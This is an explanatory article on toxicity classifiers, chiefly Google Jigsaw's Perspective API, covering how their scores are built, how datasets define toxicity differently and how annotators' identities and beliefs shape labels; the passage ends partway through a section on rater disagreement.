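# Toxicity detection as a safety objective for language models

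## What a toxicity score is and how it became a safety measure

Toxicity detection is the automatic scoring of text for rudeness, insult and abuse. A program called a toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. News sites and forums began using these classifiers in the late 2010s to help sort readers' comments. Since about 2020, developers have also applied them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of web text, some of it abusive, and can reproduce the abuse. Developers can use a classifier to measure how often a model does this, then change the model until the scores fall. Researchers call such changes detoxification and have often presented the lower scores as a gain in safety.

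Much of this work relied on a single classifier, Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw opened the service in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026.

### From a comment to a decision

Jigsaw's documentation illustrates the score with the sentence "You are an idiot." But in its first year, Perspective also rated harmless sentences like "I am a gay black woman" as toxic, Fortune (2017) reported. The explanation for both results starts with the people who labelled the classifier's training comments.

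The best-documented set of labels came from a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. Only about 1 in 100 comments in a random sample was a personal attack, which is too few to train a program on. So they added comments that users blocked for attacking others had written around the time of the block, and about 17 in 100 of those were attacks. The two samples together had 115,737 comments. At least ten crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

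If seven out of ten workers call a comment an attack, a researcher can label it either as an attack or as 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label, and the models trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's judgment. The best of them ranked a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.9 percent for the same design trained on majority labels.

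Jigsaw built the training data for its toxicity score in much the same way, but asked raters a different question. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which drew on interviews and Jigsaw's published material, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it.

Training looks for patterns that link the text to the labels. The Wikipedia model broke each comment into short runs of characters and learned which runs went with a high share of "attack" votes. Crowd workers presumably called most comments containing "you idiot" attacks, so a new comment with those characters scores high, and a misspelling that keeps most of them still scores fairly high. In its developers' tests, the model predicted other people's labels about as well as the pooled opinion of three crowd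 workers. Jigsaw has since replaced this model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that is a Transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models also use. Its 38 million labelled training records come from text that clients had sent to the service and cover 18 languages, with a heavy skew towards English. The output is still a prediction of what human annotators would say about a text.

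The comment "You are an idiot" may get a toxicity score of 0.8. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, this means that 8 people in 10 would perceive the comment as toxic. The score is a likelihood and doesn't measure severity, so a death threat and a playground insult can both score 0.9 if nine readers in ten would object to each.

A score of 0.8 can't safely be read as an 80 percent chance that a comment is toxic without knowing what sort of text the scores came from. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real forum. If 0.8 is exactly right on that set, four of every five comments with that score are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a forum where 1 comment in 100 is toxic, roughly the rate of personal attacks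 on Wikipedia, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 99, so only about 4 percent of the comments with that score would be toxic. This is a calculation for an idealised case, not a measurement.

To classify texts with the score, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which a text counts as toxic. By default, a comment plug-in for news sites rejects anything that scores above 0.8, according to Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*. Researchers often use 0.5 or 0.7. "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, so either of those thresholds correctly classifies it as toxic, but the plug-in's default lets it through because the score has to be above 0.8. This is a false negative, an abusive text that the classifier counts as harmless.

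The opposite mistake is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier counts as toxic, such as "I am a gay black woman." A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune that this happened because comments containing such phrases were very likely to also contain swear words or other offensive language, and the training data reflected that. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both as long as some harmless sentences score higher than some abusive ones.

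The consequences of a toxic rating depend on who uses the tool. Jigsaw wanted a person to make the final decision. Rieder and Skop report that its documentation discouraged fully automated moderation because machine-learning models will always make some mistakes. At the New York Times, software grouped comments by score, and moderators could act on low-scoring comments in batches. A moderator who found "I am a gay black woman" among the high-scoring comments could approve it.

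### From comment sections to language models

Perspective's purpose explains much of what its score measures. Jigsaw began in 2010 as a Google think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The researchers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* therefore defines toxicity in terms of a discussion between people, where a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave.

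Publishers had reason to want the tool because they received more comments than their moderators could read. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments, dating back to 2007, to train further models. Jigsaw (2021) reported in a press release that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The Times credited the service with letting it open about a third more articles to comments. These claims come from Jigsaw and its partners, and no later figure for daily requests seems to be public.

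Around the same time, Jigsaw's engineers noticed sudden spikes in traffic because AI companies had begun sending text in bulk. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, Perspective's lead engineer, Lucy Vasserman, recalled that clients came with "millions or billions of pieces of text" and asked whether Jigsaw could score it all in a day or a week.

In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Vasserman described two ways developers used Perspective on language models. To grade a model, a developer gives it the openings of sentences, such as those in the 2020 benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, lets it write the rest, and scores the results with Perspective. To filter training data, the developer scores the text before training and removes or reduces what scores high, so that the model has less abuse to learn from. Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI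 and Anthropic as companies that had used the tool on their models. This is her account rather than the companies', though Hartmann and colleagues cite published work in which Google and DeepMind filtered training data with Perspective.

Vasserman also warned that filtering is easy to overdo. People harass certain groups online so often, she said, that removing toxic text also removes much of the text about those groups. In a comment section, mistakenly scoring "I am a gay black woman" as toxic takes up a few seconds of a moderator's time or, at worst, hides one comment from one reader. A filter that makes the same mistake deletes harmless documents from the model's training data, usually without anyone checking individual cases. A developer who then grades the finished model with the same classifier has no way to notice the loss.

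Developers adopted Perspective, a comment-moderation tool, partly because the obvious alternative, human judgement, is slow. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that norms differ between places and cultures, the datasets keep growing, and reading large amounts of abuse can damage evaluators' mental health. Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a client's quota on request. It also had more documentation than most commercial tools and benefited from the reputations of Google and Wikimedia.

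Hartmann and colleagues add habit to these reasons. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, had built Perspective in, anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier papers had to use it too. They conclude that researchers did not necessarily choose Perspective because it was the most valid instrument available. They admit that the evidence for this self-reinforcing process is qualitative, but their explanation fits the timing, since users had found Perspective's false positives on identity terms in 2017, three years before RealToxicityPrompts appeared.

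Their review also gives the best picture of how far the tool spread through research. A search of three literature databases, plus some tracing of citations, turned up 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen of them are critiques of the tool. The team sorted the other 223 by what the researchers did with it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline against which to compare other classifiers | 83 |
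| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

In 140 of the 223 papers, nearly two thirds, researchers used Perspective's scores as a measurement rather than studying Perspective itself, so any errors in the scores carried over into their findings.

The counts for the smaller categories are somewhat uncertain. The first author labelled the papers by hand, mostly from extracts around each mention of the tool. A language model that repeated the labelling as a check agreed on the type of use in only about 80 percent of cases, and the team changed three labels after going back to the full papers. The filtering category also looks too broad. The accompanying list of datasets puts AustroTox, a collection built for detecting offensive language in Austrian German, under pre-training filtering, which suggests that fewer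 than 29 papers cleaned a language model's training data in the ordinary sense. However, the count would miss any company that filtered its data but never wrote about it.

Perspective, the service that all these papers depended on, will no longer be available from January 2027. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: AI capabilities have evolved, which has reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's mission is moving to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which keeps a record of how the classifier behaved, but the archive cannot score new text. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to test new models the way a decade of published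 papers did, or rerun those papers' tests to check their results.

The value of those results depends on three questions that cannot be answered from the score alone. The first is whether a lower score means that a model writes less text that human readers find toxic, or only less text that the classifier flags. The second is whether writing less toxic text makes the model safer, since a polite answer can also do harm. The third is whose judgement the score reflects, given that the annotators disagreed so much.

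## How datasets define toxicity differently

A toxicity score predicts how annotators would answer a question, so its meaning depends on the question. Researchers have used "toxicity" for very different questions. Jigsaw asks whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on moderating harmful content with language models, calls a text toxic if it contains vulgar or profane language, whether or not it abuses anyone. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) counts any language that conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas, even politely. A test for profanity would label "That match was fucking brilliant" toxic and "Women just aren't built for engineering" harmless, while a test for offensive ideas would do the reverse.

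### What the main datasets contain

Jigsaw released 159,571 Wikipedia comments for a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, a threat, an insult or identity hate, with several labels or none allowed. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared this set with five others in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* and found no definitions of its labels and no account of how Jigsaw had chosen the comments. They assumed that the definitions were Perspective's. They also found contradictions, such as 301 comments labelled "insult" but not "toxic", although Jigsaw treats an insult as a kind of toxicity. A later Jigsaw collection, Civil Comments, applies the toxicity label to readers' comments on news sites.

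Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, focused more narrowly on racism and sexism. They searched Twitter for slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, then labelled the tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Their 11 criteria draw on critical race theory, which studies racism in ordinary practices as well as in open hostility. A tweet counts as hate speech if, for example, it uses a racist or sexist slur, negatively stereotypes a minority, or criticises one without a well-founded argument.

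In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues tried to separate hate speech from everyday bad language, such as quoted rap lyrics. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They were told that a word, however offensive, does not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

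*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) started with five kinds of abuse: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. In trials, crowd workers kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the team merged them into "abusive". The team also dropped cyberbullying, because it involves repeated attacks, which a single tweet can't show. Workers then chose between abusive, hateful, spam and normal. The definition of abusive language mentioned profanity, while hate speech had to concern an attribute such as race, religion or gender.

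| Dataset | Texts | Sampling method | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia set | 159,571 comments | Not stated | 10% with at least one of the six labels |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Searches for slurs and terms about minorities | 12% racist, 20% sexist |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | Random choice among tweets with a word from a hate-speech lexicon | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
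| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | 87.5% random, 12.5% chosen for a strongly negative tone and an offensive word | 11% abusive, 7.5% hateful (of all judgments) |

These shares mostly reflect the sampling. Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 they had chosen for tone and wording. Almost half of all judgments were "abusive" or "hateful", and nearly all of those were about the chosen tweets.

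Sampling also affects the kind of abuse a dataset contains. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) checked the positive examples in several datasets against a list of about 1,800 offensive terms. None of these terms appeared in 72 percent of Waseem and Hovy's positives, 36 percent of Founta's and 14 percent of Davidson's. A longer list might lower all three figures, but the gap is wide. A classifier can probably do well on Davidson's tweets by spotting offensive terms, but on Waseem and Hovy's it has to recognise stereotypes and accusations in ordinary vocabulary.

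Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier could miss hate speech that contained no slurs. One tweet said that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. Crowd workers labeled it hate speech, but the classifier labeled it neither hate speech nor offensive language.

"Women just aren't built for engineering" contains no rude word either, and its label changes with the definition:

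- **Waseem and Hovy:** sexist, and therefore hate speech, because it negatively stereotypes a group.
- **Davidson and colleagues:** hate speech if the annotator thinks the writer meant to belittle women, and otherwise probably neither. The sentence would also have been unlikely to enter the dataset, since the sampling required a word from the lexicon.
- **Founta and colleagues:** not abusive, for lack of profanity, but hateful if the annotator reads it as derogatory towards women.
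- **Jigsaw's public definition:** toxic if it is disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion.

### Rude, or likely to drive someone away

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that under Jigsaw's instructions to annotators, either condition is enough.

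Suppose one friend writes to another, "You're talking shit as usual, see you Saturday." The comment is rude but won't make anyone leave the conversation, so it falls outside the public definition. An annotator who follows the instructions can still label it toxic. The definition requires both conditions and the instructions require only one, so the instructions cover every comment the definition does and may cover more. Perspective was trained on the labels and predicts this broader category. Someone who interprets its scores using the public definition will therefore tend to overestimate how many comments meet that definition.

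The same slip appears in Perspective's description of severe toxicity, which Fortuna and colleagues quote. It covers comments that are very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave a discussion".

The condition about leaving also depends on the claim that toxic comments drive people away. In a 2025 field experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's social media feeds. Those people spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and consumed less content, the opposite of what we would expect if toxic content repelled them. Observational studies have found similar patterns, such as toxic conversations on Twitter tending to grow larger trees of replies.

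This is good evidence against the idea that toxic text repels readers in general. It is weaker evidence about the people under attack, and Jigsaw's premise came from women who had been targets of harassment. A pile-on can silence its target and still increase total time on the site if it entertains enough spectators. Whether a comment is likely to make someone leave depends on the person, and Jigsaw's annotators, who saw each comment without its conversation, often had no way of knowing who that person was.

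### What happens when the definition changes

Researchers usually report how well a classifier matches a set of labels as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the flagged texts that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category that the classifier manages to flag. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives a number between 0 and 1 that is low whenever either measure is low. Davidson and colleagues' best classifier had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on hate speech, which works out to an F1 of 0.51. Its overall F1 was 0.90, because about three quarters of the tweets were merely offensive and it recognised those well.

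F1 also depends on how common the category is. A program that flags every text has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of texts that belong to the category. That program would get an F1 of 0.91 on Davidson's tweets, about 83 percent of which are hateful or offensive, and 0.18 on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

This complicates Fortuna and colleagues' comparison, which ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on their six datasets. For each category, they mixed texts that had the label with texts that had no negative label. Perspective did best on toxicity and offensive language, less well on hate speech, and worst on categories such as racism, aggression and threats. It also did better on Davidson's tweets than on the Wikipedia comment dataset from its own developer. The high share of positives in Davidson's set may explain that result, even if the datasets defined toxicity the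 same way.

Perspective scored higher on hate speech in the Davidson test than in HatEval, a collection of tweets about immigrants and women. Hateful tweets made up roughly a quarter of the Davidson test, going by the label shares, and 42 percent of HatEval. That difference doesn't explain the result, because a classifier that was equally good at both should have scored higher on HatEval. A likely reason is that HatEval's definition includes presumptions that an ethnic group is lazy or prone to crime, which a writer can express without slurs.

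Perspective also fails on categories that seem close to rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bryan Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the poor result. A program that flagged every tweet would do as well if one tweet in five were uncivil.

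However, the wrong definition is not always the main problem. In a 2025 study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective performed very poorly at finding hate speech in real-world samples, but it still beat academic models built for that task. One plausible reason is that researchers often train those models on datasets that contain a lot of abuse, while hate speech on a real platform is rare.

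In July 2026, Ren, Zhao and colleagues tried to measure directly how much worse a classifier performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, they trained a multilingual model on OLID, a set of English posts labeled "offensive" or "not offensive", and applied it without further training to MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

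| Test set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| OLID, English | 0.795 |
| MLMA, English | 0.431 |
| MLMA, French | 0.366 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 0.254 |

Both tests were in English, so Ren and colleagues attribute the drop of 0.364 between them to the change of dataset. Changing the language as well led to further drops of 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. They explain the 0.364 drop by the datasets' annotation standards. OLID's labels emphasise profanity and direct insults, whereas MLMA, collected by searching for words about identity, contains much indirect discrimination.

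That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes. Only 12 percent of the English MLMA texts counted as inoffensive, partly because Ren and colleagues treated every text not labelled purely "normal" as offensive. Labelling all of these texts offensive would give a macro-F1 of 0.47, slightly higher than the trained model's. The 0.364 therefore combines the effects of differences in definition, topic and class balance. Ren and colleagues also tested only mBERT, an older model, so newer models might not lose as much.

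A classifier's performance drops less on a new dataset when its definition of toxicity is close to that of the training data. Fortuna and colleagues note that Jigsaw's team entered Perspective in OffensEval, a 2019 contest on offensive language, without training it on the contest's data. It scored an F1 of 0.79 and came 12th out of 103 entries.

*ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found a failure in Portuguese similar to the one on MLMA. Classifiers trained on general social media posts were "nearly blind" to toxicity in data about minorities, and classifiers trained on that data also failed on the social media posts. The data about minorities is synthetic, so some of the gap may come from artificial wording. But the paper's explanation is that abuse on social media is often explicit and impulsive, while hatred of minorities is more often implicit, which matches the English results.

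### The same insult in another language

Perspective's scores also vary with the language of the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the English version. A 2025 study found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable content in other languages.

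The classifier scores German text as too toxic and Hindi text as not toxic enough, so a researcher who compared three equally hostile forums could conclude that the German one was the rudest and the Hindi one the most civil. A chatbot could likewise get a better score on a safety test in Hindi by using abusive words that the classifier doesn't recognise.

The Hindi figure concerns a single word and dates from before Jigsaw introduced its current multilingual model in 2022, so the gap may have changed. The German study appeared three years after that model, which suggests that supporting more languages has not made the scores comparable. Two possible causes are the strong skew towards English in Perspective's training data and swearing. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with English, Italian and Spanish, in which classifiers trained in one language mistook taboo words in another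 for signs of hate.

### The case for a single broad label

Some researchers knowingly use one broad label despite these differences. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) adopts Jigsaw's wording to cover hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny, obscenity and more, partly because the field already uses different names for equivalent things. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) deliberately ignores the distinction between toxicity and hate speech. It argues that most datasets use the terms almost interchangeably, so the results should barely differ. This let the researchers combine ten datasets in 17 languages, including Amharic and Thai, where requiring one exact definition might leave little to test.

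A shared label also has practical benefits. It lets researchers compare results across studies, which was part of Perspective's appeal. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) also cites evidence that merging datasets can improve classifiers.

Founta and colleagues' trials support using one broad label for several kinds of rudeness, but they count against including hate speech in it. After the team merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", at least four out of five workers agreed on almost 70 percent of the tweets. If people can't tell three labels apart, there is no reason to train a classifier to distinguish them. But workers used "hateful" differently from the other labels, so the team kept it separate.

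In *THOS* (2023), a set of tweets labeled separately for hate and offensive language, about 55 percent of the hate speech contained no offensive language. A broad label such as "toxic" can include those tweets by definition, but a classifier that relies on swear words will miss them.

The argument for merging datasets also looks weaker in the experiments of Ren and colleagues, who tried three ways of training one model on OLID and MLMA together. A combined classifier is feasible, since the model's score on OLID fell by only 0.03 to 0.04. But on the English MLMA texts it scored between 0.51 and 0.54, not far above the 0.47 from labeling every text offensive. The gains were much larger in French and Arabic.

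A common score allows fair comparisons only if the classifier makes similar errors on everything it measures. Suppose 10% of comments on each of two forums are abusive, but one forum's users write slurs and the other's write polite stereotypes. Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so the first forum would look worse. The scores are still useful for comparing explicit rudeness within one language and one kind of text. Across languages or styles of abuse, a lower score may only mean that the classifier misses more of the abuse.

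Schouten and colleagues offer a way to compare datasets that define toxicity differently. In *ToxiREX*, annotators record separate features of a comment, such as whether it targets a group, whether it concerns a quality or a behaviour, and whether it refers to the future. Researchers can then combine these features to match different definitions. A threat, for instance, is an intention to put a person or group in a bad situation in the future. The dataset covers Reddit threads in six languages. The models tested on it still have a lot of room for improvement.

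Even this project used two different definitions of toxicity. Its creators defined toxic language broadly, to include any derogatory or offensive idea. But when they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out threads likely to contain such language, the prompt asked whether each comment was "an instance of hate speech". They expected to keep most of the toxic comments anyway, since language models tend to flag too much, but the filter could have removed comments that were merely rude before any annotator saw them.

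## How the choice of annotators changes the labels

Two teams can apply the same definition of toxicity to the same comments and produce different labels if they ask different people. Most toxicity datasets reduce several raters' votes to a single label, so a classifier learns those raters' judgements, combined by whatever rule the researchers chose.

### From several votes to one label

Researchers usually take a majority vote, labeling a comment toxic if more than half of its raters say it is. They can also keep the fraction of raters who voted "toxic", much as Wulczyn and colleagues did with their Wikipedia comments. A stricter rule labels a comment toxic if even one rater says it is.

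Suppose that 20 percent of the people in group A and 80 percent of the people in group B would call a certain comment toxic. With eight raters from A and two from B, the expected mean is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

With two raters from A and eight from B, it is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

At a threshold of 0.5, the comment is labeled harmless if most raters come from A and toxic if most come from B, even though no individual rater's judgment changes. These labels are based on averages over many possible draws of raters. When only ten raters are drawn, a majority calls the comment toxic about 4 percent of the time if eight come from A, and about 85 percent of the time if eight come from B.

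If one objection is enough to label a comment toxic, the mix of groups hardly matters for this comment, because at least one of the ten raters objects more than 99 percent of the time with either mix. The number of raters does matter. If only one person in twenty finds a comment toxic, three raters have a 14 percent chance of flagging it, and ten have a 40 percent chance.

### How researchers measure agreement

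The percentage of matching votes is a poor measure of agreement, because raters who call nearly everything harmless will mostly match by accident. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used statistic, corrects for this. It compares how often raters of the same comment disagree with how often they would disagree if someone had shuffled all the votes in the dataset:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o, the observed disagreement, is how often two votes on the same comment differ. D_e, the expected disagreement, is how often two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. On a scale with several steps, the formula can count a wide gap between two ratings as more disagreement than a narrow one.

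It's risky to compare alphas between datasets that contain different amounts of abuse, because alpha compares how often raters of the same comment differ with how often two random votes differ. If 10 percent of all votes are "toxic", two random votes differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. If raters of the same comment differ 9 percent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, even though 91 percent of the pairs match. If half of all votes are "toxic", random votes differ 50 percent of the time, and the same 9 percent gives an alpha of 0.82.

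Annotators' agreement about toxicity is usually low. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.14 for the original raters of Civil Comments, Jigsaw's set of news-site comments. Ten annotators who had worked on subjective datasets before also labeled 50 of these comments. The six with at least five years of experience reached an alpha of 0.27 on toxicity, while the four with one year reached 0.40. On profanity, the two groups reached 0.59 and 0.81, respectively.

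With so few people and comments, the exact figures mean little. Still, agreement within both groups was much higher on whether a comment contained profanity than on whether it was toxic, which suggests that experience doesn't make people agree on what counts as toxic. Agreement was also low, at 0.28 and 0.20, on whether a comment would make them want to leave the discussion, which is the other half of Jigsaw's definition.

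### Who the raters are

Alpha can't show whether the disagreement is between groups of people or within them. To find out, a team from Google and Jigsaw recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35 for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. The team took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, choosing a third because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings.

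The team then compared each pool's odds of applying a label. A value below 1 in the table means that control raters were less likely to apply the label than raters in the other pool.

| Label | Control pool's odds relative to LGBTQ pool | Control pool's odds relative to African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
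| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ raters called 20 percent of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would mean that control raters called about 19.3 percent toxic. For African American raters, the difference on toxicity could easily be due to chance, although Dutta and colleagues cite the study as showing that both groups found the comments more toxic than control raters did.

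The pools differed more on individual comments than on average, because they disagreed in both directions. One commenter sarcastically remarked that a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All five control raters called the comment toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. Another commenter complained that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters called that comment toxic, and no control rater did. Perspective scored the two comments 0.56 and 0.38, so at a threshold of 0.5 its labels matched the control pool's both times.

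The control pool's mean rating differed from another pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of comments. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' means matched. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend having raters from the relevant groups label comments about identity.

However, chance probably explains part of the 12 percent. Suppose two groups of five raters come from the same population, which is evenly split on a comment, and everyone chooses either "toxic" or "not toxic". The two groups' means will be at least a point apart about 11 percent of the time. Most comments are less disputed, so chance would produce fewer gaps overall, but the study had no second control pool with which to measure how many. Raters within each pool might also disagree more about comments on identity,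 which would produce more gaps between pools even if the groups held the same range of views.

A calculation by Dutta and colleagues helps to separate disagreement between groups from disagreement within them. They paired raters from different pools and measured their agreement, correcting for chance as alpha does. Agreement between control and African American raters was 0.18, compared with 0.24 among control raters and 0.20 among African American raters. The other pairs of pools gave similar results. Raters disagreed with people in their own pool almost as often as with people outside it, so most of the disagreement isn't between the groups.

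The recruiting process may have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to score at least 75 percent on a test about toxicity, and they received explanations when they answered wrongly. People who disagreed with the definition of toxicity used in the test were therefore less likely to become raters, although the test left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's votes. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' votes ranked a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 79 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the control pool's classifier and 71 percent for the African American pool's. The order was reversed on the Civil Comments test set, where the African American pool's classifier scored 91 percent, the control pool's 90 and the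 LGBTQ pool's 87. Each test set has its own annotators, and a classifier scores well if it agrees with them, so a better score is weak evidence that one pool's judgement is better than another's.

### What the raters believe

Annotators' beliefs may affect their labels more than their identity does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 American crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "Where is white history month?". Five were in African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including one that measured racist beliefs through statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment towards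 minorities.

The higher people scored on that questionnaire, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Squaring it shows that differences in these beliefs could account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Race made much less difference. Black workers rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white workers at 3.59. A team that balances its raters by race but ignores their beliefs could still get skewed labels.

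The findings on AAE are weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Contrary to the team's prediction, Black and white raters didn't differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Some of those posts contained swear words or slurs, so the difference may partly reflect attitudes to vulgar language, which conservatives also rated as more offensive in the first study.

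Sap and colleagues then compared the second study's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team calls this analysis a pilot. It hints that a classifier's scores can match some raters' judgments more closely than others', even if its developers never meant to favour anyone.

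### Raters who judge a chatbot

The same problem arises when people label a language model's output. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 American raters with a mix of ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, and each rater judged the chatbot's final reply in all 350 conversations. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation.

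The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the team recorded that rater's overall judgement of the reply as "unsafe". This applies the strict any-objection rule to one person's answers instead of to several people's votes. After the team removed 19 raters for careless work, 33 percent of the overall judgements were "unsafe", just over 60 percent were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

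If one rater's "unsafe" vote had been enough, almost every conversation would probably have counted as unsafe. The raters' majority vote differed from the label given by Google's own safety experts in 34 percent of conversations, and in most of these the expert had said "unsafe" and the majority "safe". This difference arose from choosing a crowd over experts, even before considering who was in the crowd.

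Aroyo and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed within each ethnic group. Latino raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while white raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Whether one group appears to agree more than another can therefore depend on the statistic used.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

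Majority voting makes sense if every comment has a correct label that careful people would find. Votes for any other label are then mistakes, and collecting more votes cancels them out. Raters do make plenty of mistakes. The 19 people removed from DICES included some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), some raters outside the United States also claim to be there to get better-paid work, then misunderstand American terms.

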